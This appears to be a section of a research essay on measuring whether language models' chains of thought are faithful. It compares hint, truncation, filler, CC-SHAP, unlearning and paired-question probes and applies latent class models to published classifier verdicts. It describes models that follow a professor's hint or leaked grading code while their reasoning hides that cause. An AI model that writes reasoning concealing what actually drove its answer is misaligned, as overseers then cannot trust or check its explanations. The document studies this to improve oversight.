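Lanham and colleagues found that the effect of the chain of thought varied widely between tasks. It changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, because the model could usually answer those without it.

A probe that flags every unchanged answer would therefore flag more than 90% of the science explanations. If 300 out of 1,000 are unfaithful, as in the running example, then even a probe that caught all 300 would also flag at least 600 of the 700 faithful ones, so its specificity could not exceed 14%.

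An unchanged answer is poor evidence that an explanation is unfaithful, although most of those explanations may be. A model that can work out an answer internally may still write down the same steps accurately, just as a teacher can explain a sum she could solve without the explanation. Lanham and colleagues themselves say that reasoning produced after the conclusion is settled can still be faithful.

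The same problem affects comparisons between models. On seven of eight tasks, Lanham and colleagues found that a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one did. They concluded that more capable models often produce less faithful reasoning. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on three other families of models and found that weak models had a different reason for not changing their answers. Some simply favoured a particular letter. To correct for this, the researchers used

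corrected score = (share of answers that stay the same with and without reasoning) / (share of answers that keep the same letter when the options are shuffled).

After the correction, the weak models no longer looked very unfaithful, and the score closely tracked accuracy. The R² between the two rose from 0.025 to 0.74. Bentham and colleagues doubt that a score so closely tied to accuracy can measure faithfulness well, and suggest that the knowledge in a capable model's reasoning steps may also be stored in its parameters.

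*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports experiments in which reasoning left the answer unchanged mostly on questions where the model already leaned strongly towards one option, while unfaithfulness was more likely where the model leaned only weakly. If that is right, damage probes raise most of their flags on questions where unfaithfulness is less likely.

#### Other errors of the damage probes

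Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, point out that deleting a fact from the text does not delete it from the model. A model that relied on the fact may be able to supply it again, in which case the probe marks a faithful explanation as unfaithful. A model may also follow an inserted mistake because it prioritizes the text in its context, even if the original sentence had no influence on its answer. The probe then marks an unfaithful explanation as faithful.

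Damaged text is also unlike the model's usual input. Lanham and colleagues noticed that long strings of dots slightly lowered accuracy on some tasks, perhaps for this reason. If an answer changes only because the text is unusual, the probe still counts the explanation as faithful.

Any reasoning that influences the answer passes a damage probe, even if it gives a misleading account of how the model reached that answer. This is the most serious kind of miss, and it can happen without any technical fault.

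### One question with two verdicts

Zaman and Srivastava describe a case in which a model that had received a hint treated an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay clear. An invented question of the same kind shows how two probes can disagree. Suppose a model has to say what an electrical path needs in order to carry a current, and the options include (A) a conductor and (B) an unobstructed space. Without a hint it chooses A. Then the researcher adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and the model writes:

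*An electrical path is a kind of path. Nothing can move along a path that is blocked, so the path must be free of obstacles. The answer is B.*

The hint probe flags this explanation, because the answer switched to B and the text never mentions the professor.

In the filler probe, the researcher keeps the question and the hint but replaces the reasoning with three dots. Suppose the model now goes back to A. Replacing the reasoning changed the answer, so the explanation passes the probe.

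Both probes worked properly. The professor's opinion led the model to argue for B, and the model needed the bad argument to reach that answer. Under the definition of faithfulness used here, the flag seems to be the better verdict, because someone who read only the reasoning would blame a confusion about the word "path" and never suspect the professor.

Zaman and Srivastava would hesitate to call such an explanation unfaithful. They argue that any short text must leave out most of what happens in a large network, so an omission may show only that the explanation is incomplete. This distinction affects many cases. For one model and one set of science questions, the filler probe cleared 531 of the 1,181 explanations that the hint probe had flagged.

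They offer two further pieces of evidence. One comes from moving the reasoning to a prompt without the hint and measuring

indirect effect = P(hinted answer, given the plain question and the reasoning written with the hint) − P(hinted answer, given the plain question and the reasoning written without it).

Under the professor hint, this effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models they tested, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint. The text therefore carries some of the hint's influence. But a made-up justification for B would too, so the result doesn't show whether the account is incomplete or false.

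The other comes from repeated sampling. Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 chains per question and estimated the probability that at least one of *k* chains acknowledges the hint. For one model given the professor hint, the probability approached 0.9 at *k* = 16. They take this as a sign that the model can report the hint but often leaves it out for brevity.

A high figure is less impressive than it seems, because 16 chains that each had an independent 13% chance of acknowledging the hint would produce at least one acknowledgement 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89). Zaman and Srivastava reply that chance would not explain why the curve stayed almost flat for metadata hints, but it might if the starting rate was low enough. In their main test on science questions, the same model acknowledged the metadata hint in only 10 of 2,282 cases, and at that rate 16 attempts would produce an acknowledgement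 7% of the time. An overseer also usually has only one explanation to judge, and that explanation isn't made more faithful by the possibility that the model could have written a better one.

### Agreement between attributions

The attribution probe changes neither the question nor the reasoning. CC-SHAP, the version Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) present in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, measures how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two. If the answer depended mainly on one part of the prompt and the explanation on another, the explanation probably isn't an account of that answer.

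Each word's contribution is its Shapley value, the average change in the output's probability when the word is added to different combinations of the other words. The final score is the cosine similarity of the two sets of contributions, which is 1 if they are proportional and −1 if they are exactly opposed.

Here are some invented values for the electrical question, with only three parts of the prompt:

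| | Professor's opinion | "electrical" | "path" | Similarity to the answer's values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | |
| Reasoning that ignores the professor | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Reasoning that credits the professor | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.99 |

An overseer who set the cut-off at 0.5 would flag the first explanation and clear the second. Nothing in the score determines where the cut-off should be, and moving the cut-off trades sensitivity against specificity, as it does for a blood test that measures a concentration.

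An accurate explanation can score badly if it is mostly background. A model might define an electrical path in a paragraph and then say in one sentence that it is following the professor. Most of the explanation would depend on words in the prompt that hardly affected the answer, so the probe might flag the explanation.

CC-SHAP can miss a false explanation if it depends on the same parts of the prompt as the answer. Suppose a model's answer depends heavily on a professor's opinion in the prompt, but its explanation says, "The professor's opinion played no part in my choice." That sentence also depends heavily on the part of the prompt about the professor, so the two sets of contributions would match even though the sentence is false. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore present CC-SHAP as a test of self-consistency, meaning whether a model uses the input in the same way when it answers and when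 it explains.

CC-SHAP has one practical advantage over probes that depend on the answer changing. Weak models such as GPT-2 often give the same answer however researchers change the input, which makes them look consistent. CC-SHAP can still detect differences in how these models use the input. But it takes so much computation that Sun and colleagues used it only to evaluate their models, not to train them.

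### Unlearning a reasoning step

To get around the problem that a model can restore deleted text, Tutek and colleagues remove the knowledge from the model itself. Their probe works as follows:

1. Ask the model for an answer with a chain of thought and again without one. Continue only if the answers match.
2. Split the chain into sentences, and treat each as one reasoning step.
3. For each step, take a fresh copy of the model and train it to make the content words of that step less likely. A penalty keeps the copy's other outputs close to the original's.
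4. Ask each altered copy for an answer without a chain of thought.
5. Clear the explanation if at least one copy gives a different answer, and flag it if none does.

The researchers check each alteration in two ways. "Efficacy" is the fall in the step's probability as a fraction of its original value. "Specificity" is the share of 20 other questions from the same dataset on which the altered model keeps its answer, and is unrelated to the medical term. Across four models and four datasets, average efficacy ranged from 19% to 72%, and specificity from 95% to over 99%.

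Unlearning changed the answer for 22% to 71% of explanations, depending on the model and dataset. It changed the answer more often than inserting mistakes did in 12 of the 16 combinations. The altered models also reasoned differently. Tutek and colleagues had a language model judge the cases where the answer had changed both with and without reasoning, and it found that the new chain supported a different answer in 67% to 94% of them. This suggests that unlearning removed more than specific wording.

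#### What an unchanged answer means

Tutek and colleagues give three reasons why unlearning might leave an answer unchanged. The explanation may be unfaithful, the unlearning may have failed, or the model may have had several good routes to the answer and lost only one. The last two are false flags, so the researchers treat the share of explanations the probe clears as a lower bound on the share that are faithful. In medical terms, they expect the probe's specificity to be imperfect but don't claim to know by how much.

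The average efficacy of unlearning was strongly correlated with the share of changed answers (0.935). Tutek and colleagues take this as a sign that the explanations are generally faithful and that better unlearning would confirm more of them. It could also mean that heavier interference with a model changes more of its answers regardless of the target. Their specificity check makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

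An unfaithful explanation can also pass the probe by accident, because one changed answer is enough. In the worst setting, altered models changed about 5% of their answers to other questions. If the tested answer were equally likely to change by accident at each step, and these changes were independent, a chain of five irrelevant steps would have a 23% chance of passing (1 − 0.95⁵), and longer chains would have a higher chance. Sun and colleagues instead use the share of steps that change the answer, which avoids favoring longer chains in this way.

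Unlearning can also miss unfaithful explanations in a similar way to the damage probes because, as Sun and colleagues note, it can test only knowledge that the explanation states. In the electrical example, removing the idea that a path must be clear might well change the answer. The explanation would then pass, even though the probe had not tested the professor's influence.

### Contradictory answers to paired questions

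Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, ask models ordinary questions in pairs, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?". A model that answers no to both has contradicted itself. If its reasoning sounds sensible both times, at least one of the two explanations is suspect. Unlike the probes described so far, this one doesn't require interfering with the prompt, the text or the model, or taking detailed measurements from the model.

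One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was further south, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no, giving the reason that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. Asked whether the salt flat was further south, it responded that the comparison makes no sense for places on different continents, and incorrectly answered no again. Over 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second, for accuracies of 99% and 37%.

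A single contradiction could be a slip, so the researchers collected ten responses to each question and flagged a pair only if it met three conditions:

- The accuracy on the two questions differs by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model's answers to all questions of that type lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
- The question with the lower accuracy is the one whose correct answer goes against that lean.

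The idea is that the model leans towards an answer because of the form of the question and then finds reasons for it. The probe flagged 13.49% of 4,834 pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

A second language model decides whether each response says yes or no. This is much easier than deciding whether a chain acknowledges a hint. When the researchers repeated the step for three models with a stronger judge, the two judges agreed on 99.3% of responses. Ambiguity is a more worrying source of false flags, since "no" to both questions is reasonable if the comparison is meaningless. The researchers used a language model to filter out ambiguous pairs. They also retested eight models with low rates, using many more responses, and on average 76% of the flagged pairs still met the conditions. The other 24% may have been flagged by chance.

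Even a pair that passes all these checks has another possible explanation. Changing the order of the names might change which facts the model recalls, so both explanations could faithfully describe reasoning from different facts. Arcuschin and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the lean towards yes or no can be partly detected inside the model before it starts to reason, but they describe their evidence as preliminary.

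The probe misses any consistent unfaithfulness. Suppose a model picks the later of two films by how familiar the titles are, but its explanations always cite release dates. Its answers to both questions would match, so the probe would not flag it. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore call consistency a necessary but not sufficient condition for faithfulness.

An overseer who wants to combine probes also has to deal with a verdict that applies to a pair of questions rather than to a single explanation. Gemini answered the second question correctly in some of its attempts, and a flag on the pair does not show which chains were unfaithful.

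### Removing parts of the input

Some explanations consist of a list of the input features that mattered most. A lender's notice might name an applicant's income and existing debts, for example. The natural test is to remove features and see how the model's output changes. Shanklin and colleagues set out two standard measures, which come from earlier work by DeYoung and colleagues. With *s* as the probability the model gives to the output under explanation,

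sufficiency = *s*(whole input) − *s*(only the named features)

comprehensiveness = *s*(whole input) − *s*(everything except the named features).

A faithful list should have a low sufficiency score, because the named features alone should support the output, and a high comprehensiveness score, because removing them should reduce that support.

Suppose a model gives a refusal a probability of 0.90, and the explanation cites income and debts. Given only income and debts, the model gives 0.88, so sufficiency is 0.02 and the explanation passes that test. Given everything except income and debts, the model gives 0.84, so comprehensiveness is only 0.06, and an overseer who required at least 0.20 would flag the same explanation.

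This can happen when features overlap. The applicant's job and card balances may carry much the same information as income and debts, so the model can reach its decision without the named features even if it normally relies on them. The flag is false in that case, but correct if the model actually relied on the job and card balances, and we can't tell which is true from the two scores alone.

Removing features also creates inputs unlike those the model learned from, as Shanklin and colleagues note. If income is removed from an application, the model's output may drop only because the form is strange. The drop raises the comprehensiveness score, which can make a list of features look faithful even if they had little to do with the original decision.

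To use these measures on a chain of thought, someone would first have to turn the prose into a list of features. A mistake in that list would affect both scores.

### What the probes need and what they share

The probes an overseer can run depend on their access to the model. An outside auditor may see only text, while a developer can also see probabilities and change the model's weights (its parameters).

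| Probe | Explanation text | Answer probabilities | Model weights | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | Read | No | No | Judges whether the text acknowledges the hint |
| Truncation | Altered | Optional | No | No |
| Inserted mistake | Altered | Optional | No | Writes the mistake |
| Paraphrase | Altered | Optional | No | Rewords the text |
| Filler tokens | Replaced | Optional | No | No |
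| CC-SHAP | Read | Yes | No | No |
| Unlearning | Split into steps | For checking the unlearning | Altered | No |
| Paired questions | Read | No | No | Reads the answers and filters out ambiguous pairs |
| Feature removal | Only the list of features | Yes | No | Only if the explanation is prose |

Probes in the same row of the next table have something in common that could make them wrong about the same explanations.

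| Shared ingredient | Probes | Likely shared error |
|---|---|---|
| The answer must depend on the written text | Truncation, inserted mistake, filler tokens | False flags on easy questions |
| The answer must depend on something the explanation states | The three above, unlearning | Misses when the text has influence but omits the main cause |
| Incomplete or unnatural inputs | Truncation, filler tokens, CC-SHAP, feature removal | Wrong verdicts when the strange input itself alters the output |
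| A language model that reads or rewrites text | Planted hint, inserted mistake, paraphrase, paired questions | Errors on texts that the second model misreads |

The first row causes the most trouble for a latent class model. If an overseer used truncation, inserted mistakes and filler tokens as three separate tests, the results would often agree, mainly because all three depend on how easy the question is. The model would then tend to sort explanations by question difficulty and estimate that the probes detect unfaithfulness well.

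Choosing probes from different rows reduces this risk but creates a coverage problem. Unlearning gives a verdict only when the model's answer is the same with and without its reasoning. A simple comparison of the two answers would flag all of these cases, and the filler probe would probably flag most of them. A probe that flags every case in a set does no better than chance on that set (its J is zero), so its verdicts there can't help estimate the accuracy of the other probes.

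The planted hint, CC-SHAP and unlearning share no row of the table, which is a reason to use them together. But an overseer can get results from all three on the same explanation only if the question has a definite answer, a hint changes the model's answer, and the model gives the hinted answer even without its reasoning. This rules out open-ended work such as writing code, and problems the model can solve only by reasoning in text.

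## A trial of the two-test method on published verdicts

The two-population method of Hui and Walter needs verdicts from two tests on the same cases, in sets with different prevalences. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, published counts of this kind for the hint probe. They cover the 10,276 cases from *Lie to Me* in which one of 12 open-weight models switched to the hinted answer after a text hint. Young used three classifiers to decide whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint:

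- A keyword search looks for phrases such as "professor suggested", with a separate list of patterns for each type of hint.
- The pipeline runs the same search first. If nothing matches, three language models read the chain and vote.
- The judge is a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which reads every chain.

These are three ways of doing the last step of one probe, so they address a narrower question than whether an explanation is faithful. The condition tested for is that the chain does not acknowledge the hint that changed the answer. A classifier flags a chain if it finds no acknowledgement.

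The keyword search found acknowledgements in 74.4% of the chains, the pipeline in 82.6% and the judge in 69.7%. The choice of classifier also changed how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 with the pipeline, at 98.9%, but seventh with the judge, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.67, but with only 12 models its 95% interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90.

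Much of the disagreement goes one way. For the sycophancy hint, the judge flagged 883 chains that the pipeline cleared, and the reverse happened only twice. In a typical case the model notes that the professor suggested B, analyses the question and says that it also arrives at B. The keyword search counts the mention, while the judge's instructions require the answer to depend on the hint. (Which of these is the right definition is a separate dispute.)

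Even judges with the same definition can disagree. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 replication from Redwood Research, gave Claude Opus 4.8 and the older Claude 3 Opus the same instructions and the same DeepSeek R1 transcripts to judge. In one transcript, R1 had to say what doctors should do when a competent 87-year-old patient refuses insulin. Its reasoning kept settling on C, while noting that B was the expected answer in leaked grading code, and its final answer was B. Both judges agreed that the reasoning mentioned the code, but only Claude Opus 4.8 decided that the answer depended on it. Across the transcripts, Claude 3 Opus found significantly less faithfulness, and the researchers had no ground truth to settle which judge was right.

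Young had no human labels either, and recommends reporting a range, such as 69.7% to 82.6%. A range is more honest than a single figure, but the true rate could lie outside it if both classifiers tend to err in the same direction. Estimates of each classifier's error rates would be more useful, if they can be calculated from the counts.

### What kappa measures

Young summarises the agreement between the pipeline and the judge with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

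kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For the grader hint, the two classifiers agreed on 80.8% of chains. The pipeline cleared 80.6% and the judge 77.7%, so independent verdicts would have agreed on 0.806 × 0.777 + 0.194 × 0.223 = 67.0%. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, is therefore (0.808 − 0.670) / (1 − 0.670) = 0.42. For sycophancy, the observed agreement was 56.5% and the chance agreement 53.7%, which gives a kappa of 0.06.

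Kappa depends on prevalence as well as on the classifiers. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes. Kappa was 0.18 when 52 of those agreements were "yes" and one was "no". When the researchers rebalanced the agreements to 27 and 26, kappa rose to 0.77, although overall agreement was the same. Similarly, in the running example, probes A and B have a kappa of 0.48 in the set with 30% unfaithful explanations and 0.20 in the set with 5%, although neither probe has changed.

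*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* notes that agreement with a gold standard is often called validity, and that agreement with another rater is often called reliability. Kappa here measures reliability. A value of 0.06 shows that an overseer cannot swap one classifier for the other on sycophancy hints, but it does not show which of them is wrong.

### Applying the two-population method

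The calculation that follows is our own and is not in Young's paper. It treats the pipeline and the judge as the two tests and the five hint types as populations. We leave out the keyword search because it is the first stage of the pipeline, so the two share errors by design. (Its published figures are also inconsistent, since its rates for the five hint types average 81.9% rather than 74.4%.)

The counts, rearranged from Young's table of verdicts, are:

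| Hint type | Cases | Pipeline flags | Judge flags | Both flag | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 56 (2.8%) | 937 (46.1%) | 54 | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 650 | 204 (31.4%) | 419 (64.5%) | 152 | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 607 (39.6%) | 461 (30.1%) | 310 | 0.36 |
| Grader | 2,829 | 548 (19.4%) | 631 (22.3%) | 318 | 0.42 |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 376 (11.6%) | 667 (20.6%) | 235 | 0.35 |

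*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* sums up the method's assumptions: different prevalences, constant accuracy and independent errors.

For any two hint types, let *D*₁ be the difference in the pipeline's flag rates and *D*₂ the difference in the judge's, and let *M* be *D*₁ × *D*₂. Let *C*₁ and *C*₂ be the covariances of the two classifiers' flags in the first and second hint type. The difference in prevalence, *d*, then satisfies

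1/*d*² = 2(*C*₁ + *C*₂)/*M* + 1 + ((*C*₁ − *C*₂)/*M*)².

The pipeline's J is *D*₁/*d* and the judge's is *D*₂/*d*. With the running example's two sets, the formula gives 1/*d*² = 16, so *d* is 0.25, as before.

Consistency and unethical hints show how it works on real counts:

1. The pipeline's flag rates differ by 0.1975 and the judge's by 0.4382, so *M* is 0.0866.
2. The covariances are 0.0315 for consistency and 0.0487 for unethical.
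3. The formula gives 1/*d*² = 1.854 + 1 + 0.039 = 2.893, so *d* is 0.588.
4. J is 0.1975 / 0.588 = 0.336 for the pipeline and 0.4382 / 0.588 = 0.745 for the judge.
5. The two prevalences add up to 1 − *d*(*C*₁ − *C*₂)/*M* = 1.117. Since they differ by 0.588, they are 85% and 26%.
6. The pipeline's sensitivity is its flag rate plus (1 − prevalence) × J, or 0.314 + 0.148 × 0.336 = 0.36. The other error rates follow in the same way.

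All ten pairs are in the next table. The differences are in percentage points, first hint type minus second.

| Pair | Pipeline difference | Judge difference | Pipeline: sensitivity, specificity | Judge: sensitivity, specificity | Prevalences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, grader | −16.6 | +23.8 | No solution | No solution | |
| Sycophancy, unethical | −8.9 | +25.4 | No solution | No solution | |
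| Sycophancy, metadata | −36.9 | +16.0 | No solution | No solution | |
| Consistency, metadata | −8.3 | +34.4 | No solution | No solution | |
| Consistency, sycophancy | +28.6 | +18.4 | 0.46, **1.02** | 0.74, 0.57 | 70%, 10% |
| Metadata, grader | +20.3 | +7.8 | 0.85, **1.08** | 0.48, 0.88 | 51%, 30% |
| Metadata, unethical | +28.0 | +9.5 | 0.94, **1.06** | 0.48, 0.85 | 46%, 18% |
| Consistency, grader | +12.0 | +42.2 | 0.35, 0.93 | 0.77, **1.22** | 87%, 45% |
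| Grader, unethical | +7.7 | +1.7 | **1.58**, **1.04** | 0.52, 0.83 | 14%, 10% |
| Consistency, unethical | +19.8 | +43.8 | 0.36, 0.97 | 0.75, 0.99 | 85%, 26% |

Four pairs have no solution and five give a probability above 1 (in bold). Only the last pair gives an answer that could be true.

### Why nine pairs fail

If two tests are both better than chance, and each is equally accurate in both populations, both must flag more cases in the population with the higher prevalence. In the first four pairs, the two tests' flag rates move in opposite directions. For example, the pipeline flags far fewer sycophancy chains than metadata chains, while the judge flags more.

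Shared errors cannot explain this, because they affect how often two tests flag the *same* case, not how often each test flags cases overall. One classifier being worse than chance cannot explain it either. The two flag rates would then move in opposite directions in every pair, but in six pairs they move together. So either at least one classifier's accuracy varies with the type of hint, or the two classifiers are not measuring the same condition.

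The pipeline's accuracy probably varies by hint type. The search patterns that Young lists for sycophancy include the bare words "stanford professor", so the pipeline clears almost any chain that mentions the hint, even one that rejects it. The patterns for metadata match only the tag's name or words like "metadata". If a model writes only that an answer fits the "expected format", none of these patterns match, though the judge counts this as an acknowledgement.

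*Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* warns that when accuracy differs between two populations, a pooled estimate is too high for one and too low for the other.

#### Impossible values and sampling error

The counts suggest that the specificity of 1.02 for consistency and sycophancy is not just a true value slightly below 1 that chance variation pushed past it. Both classifiers flag more chains in the consistency set, so if the model were right, unacknowledged hints would be more common there. A larger share of the pipeline's flags would then be correct in that set, and the judge should confirm a higher percentage of them. Instead, the judge confirmed 152 of 204 in the consistency set (75%) and 54 of 56 in the sycophancy set (96%). The gap is about 3.6 standard errors in the opposite direction from what the model implies.

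The worst-looking result, a sensitivity of 1.58 for grader and unethical hints, is the one that could easily be sampling error. The judge's flag rates for these hints differ by only 1.7 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.1, so the data are only weak evidence that the prevalences differ. The same problem arose in *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test*, a study of schistosomiasis in African livestock. The study had planned to treat abattoir animals and live animals as two populations, but their observed prevalences were similar, so it combined the two groups and relied on prior knowledge about one of the tests.

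These standard errors treat the cases as independent. Young used the same 498 questions for every model and hint, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

#### Errors the classifiers may share

The independence assumption is also doubtful. The three models in the pipeline's panel received the same prompt as the judge, so a chain that makes the prompt hard to apply could lead all of them to misclassify it. The panel also received at most 4,000 characters of each chain, or roughly 700 words, and the judge at most 8,000, with the middle cut out. The median chain from OLMo-3-7B-Think was 3,818 tokens (word pieces) long, well over either limit. If a long chain acknowledged the hint only in the part that both cuts removed, both classifiers could wrongly flag it unless the keyword search found the acknowledgement first.

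It is hard to tell how much this matters, because either shared errors or varying accuracy could explain the impossible values in the five pairs. *Evaluation of the accuracy of the IDvet serological test for Mycoplasma bovis*, a study of cattle in New Zealand, could defend independence because one of its tests detects antibodies and the other detects bacterial DNA. There is no comparable argument for two classifiers that read the same text. Even with that argument available, the study cautions that critics have called Hui-Walter models "weakly identifiable", meaning that the results can be very sensitive to wrong assumptions.

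### The one answer that could be true

In the estimates from the consistency and unethical hints, the pipeline detects only 36% of unacknowledged hints and the judge detects 75%, while both almost always clear chains that acknowledge the hint. By these estimates, the models failed to acknowledge the hint in 85% of the consistency cases and 26% of the unethical ones. Both figures are above the range between the two classifiers' own flag rates, which is 31% to 64% for consistency and 12% to 21% for unethical. If the estimates were right, a report that gave only the range would understate how often the models fail to acknowledge the hint.

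With two tests and two populations, there are no spare counts to test the model with, so the plausibility of these figures is not enough reason for an overseer to report them. *Latent class modeling to compare testing platforms for detection of antibodies*, a study of chlamydia tests, advises caution with estimates from any such model and reports that its software could not calculate confidence intervals for them.

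A quite different account fits the same counts. If the judge never errs, the prevalences are its flag rates, 64% for consistency and 21% for unethical. The pipeline's sensitivity is then nearly equal for the two hints, at 36% (152 of 419) for consistency and 35% (235 of 667) for unethical, but its specificity is 0.77 for consistency and 0.95 for unethical. This account drops only the assumption that the pipeline's specificity is the same for both hints, and the pipeline uses different search patterns for them. Dropping it lowers the estimated share of unacknowledged consistency hints from 85% to 64%.

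The answer also only narrowly avoids an impossible value. If the pipeline had cleared five more of the 419 consistency chains that the judge flagged, the judge's estimated specificity would have been above 1. Since there were ten pairs to try, finding one such answer is weak evidence that the assumptions hold for that pair.

Using all five hint types together would provide a check on the model, because they give 15 independent counts for only nine unknowns. But the model already fails that check, since no single set of error rates can make the classifiers move together between some pairs of hint types and in opposite directions between others. An overseer who had collected only consistency and unethical hints would have seen no sign of this failure.

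An overseer might get better populations by comparing models on one hint type instead of comparing hint types. This would keep the wording of the hint and the search patterns the same, and the prevalences would probably differ enough. With the metadata hint, Young's judge found acknowledgements in 88.6% of the chains from Qwen3.5-27B and 26.7% of those from Seed-1.6-Flash. Young has released the verdicts on individual cases, so anyone can try this. The overseer would still have to show that the classifiers classify both models' writing equally well, and the pipeline's panel and the judge would still be using the same prompt.

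## Whether the probes measure one property

The two-test model may have failed to fit the pipeline and the judge because they were measuring different conditions. That would violate a basic assumption of latent class models, that all the verdicts depend on one hidden state. The model's two classes are also unlabeled, so an overseer who calls one of them "unfaithful" is interpreting the result. That interpretation can be wrong even if the model fits and the probes err independently.

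### What a latent class stands for

Medical researchers face this problem when their tests detect different stages of a disease. Denwood, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *All that glitters is not gold*, explain it with an intestinal roundworm. Their imagined study looks for schoolchildren with a patent infection, meaning one with egg-producing female worms. The meaning of the latent class depends on which tests the researchers combine:

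| Tests | Approximate meaning of the class |
|---|---|
| Two egg counts, a test for worm proteins and a DNA test | Worms of any age in the intestine |
| Two egg counts on separate stool samples | Eggs in the child's stool |
| Two egg counts on the same sample | Eggs in that sample |
| One egg count, the protein test and an antibody test | Infection now or in the past |

A child who has eggs in the stool but, by chance, none in the sample counts as positive in the second row but not in the third. Both egg counts therefore look much more sensitive in the third row, although the laboratory procedure is the same. In the fourth row, the antibody test makes the other two tests look less accurate, since they cannot detect an infection that has ended. Denwood and colleagues would leave the antibody test out, and they point out that adding tests does not always help.

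They recommend drawing a diagram that leads from the disease, through each biological step, to each test result. The latent class is roughly the last step that all the results share.

Some published studies combine tests with different targets. *Molecular, parasitological and clinical diagnosis of female genital schistosomiasis* fitted a two-class model to a genital DNA test, an examination of the cervix and a urine test, and defined the class as genital disease. The urine test mainly detects eggs passed in urine. The researchers included it because the same infection causes the genital disease, but a woman can have the infection without the disease. The class may therefore be closer to "infected" than to "has genital disease".

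#### When there are really three groups

A two-class model also assumes that the condition is either present or absent. *Accuracy of parasitological and immunological tests for the screening of human schistosomiasis* notes that latent classes can instead represent several levels of a disease. If some cases are mild and the model has no class for them, it divides them between the "present" and "absent" classes.

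Suppose that 20% of explanations conceal the model's main reason, 20% mention it but play it down, and 60% are faithful. Three probes each flag 90% of the first group, 50% of the second and 10% of the third, and they err independently within each group. The three-probe formulas then give the last row of this table:

| What counts as unfaithful | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
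| Concealing the reason | 20% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Concealing it or playing it down | 40% | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Whatever the two-class model finds | 31% | 0.82 | 0.87 |

The estimates reproduce the counts exactly, but they match neither definition. An overseer who reported that 31% of the explanations were unfaithful could not say what the other 69% had in common.

### How medical studies report their models

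*Latent Class Models in Diagnostic Studies When There is No Reference Standard* (2014) reviewed 64 studies, most of them of infectious diseases. In 61% of the applications, the model assumed two classes with independent errors. The reviewers call it essential to check such assumptions and report the results, but 28% of the studies gave no information for verifying the assumptions or the model's performance. They conclude that readers often cannot judge whether the results are valid.

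Three years later, a group of mostly veterinary researchers published a reporting guideline, STARD-BLCM. It adapts STARD, the usual checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, to Bayesian latent class models. *Reporting guidelines for diagnostic accuracy studies that use Bayesian latent class models* explains that researchers should describe the target condition explicitly, because the model and what the tests detect together define the hidden state. They also need to interpret that state biologically.

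A study could follow every item on the guideline's checklist and still combine tests that detect different things, though readers could see that from its report. EQUATOR Network's *STARD-BLCM*, the catalogue entry for the guideline, warns that reporting guidelines are not tools for judging a study's design.

### Several tests on the same models

Parcalabescu and Frank made the first broad comparison of faithfulness tests in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. They ran eight tests, including their own CC-SHAP, on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The models are now old and were small even then, but the results show clearly how such tests can conflict. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the tests counted these shares of the chains of thought as faithful:

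| Test | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 2 7B, chat version | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | 1% | 38% | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 47% | 71% | 100% |
| Truncation | 53% | 27% | 0% |
| Filler tokens | 57% | 27% | 0% |
| Inserted mistake | 58% | 18% | 0% |

The spread within a column is weak evidence that the tests measure different properties, since tests with different error rates would give different totals even if they measured the same one. The differences between columns are more informative. If all five tests measured the same property better than chance, and each was equally accurate on every model, their rates would rise and fall together from model to model. But the chat version looks more faithful than the basic version on the first two tests and less faithful on the other three.

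All five tests partly measure how easily a model's answer changes. The paraphrase test and this version of the hint test pass an explanation if the answer stays the same, while the other three pass it only if the answer changes. GPT-2 rarely changes its answer, so its explanations tend to pass the first two tests and fail the other three. A latent class model fitted to these verdicts might well sort explanations by how easily the answer changes instead of by faithfulness, and it would then rate some of the tests as worse than chance.

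Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that CC-SHAP and the other tests measure only self-consistency. They consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could produce its answers and explanations through separate internal processes that happen to agree.

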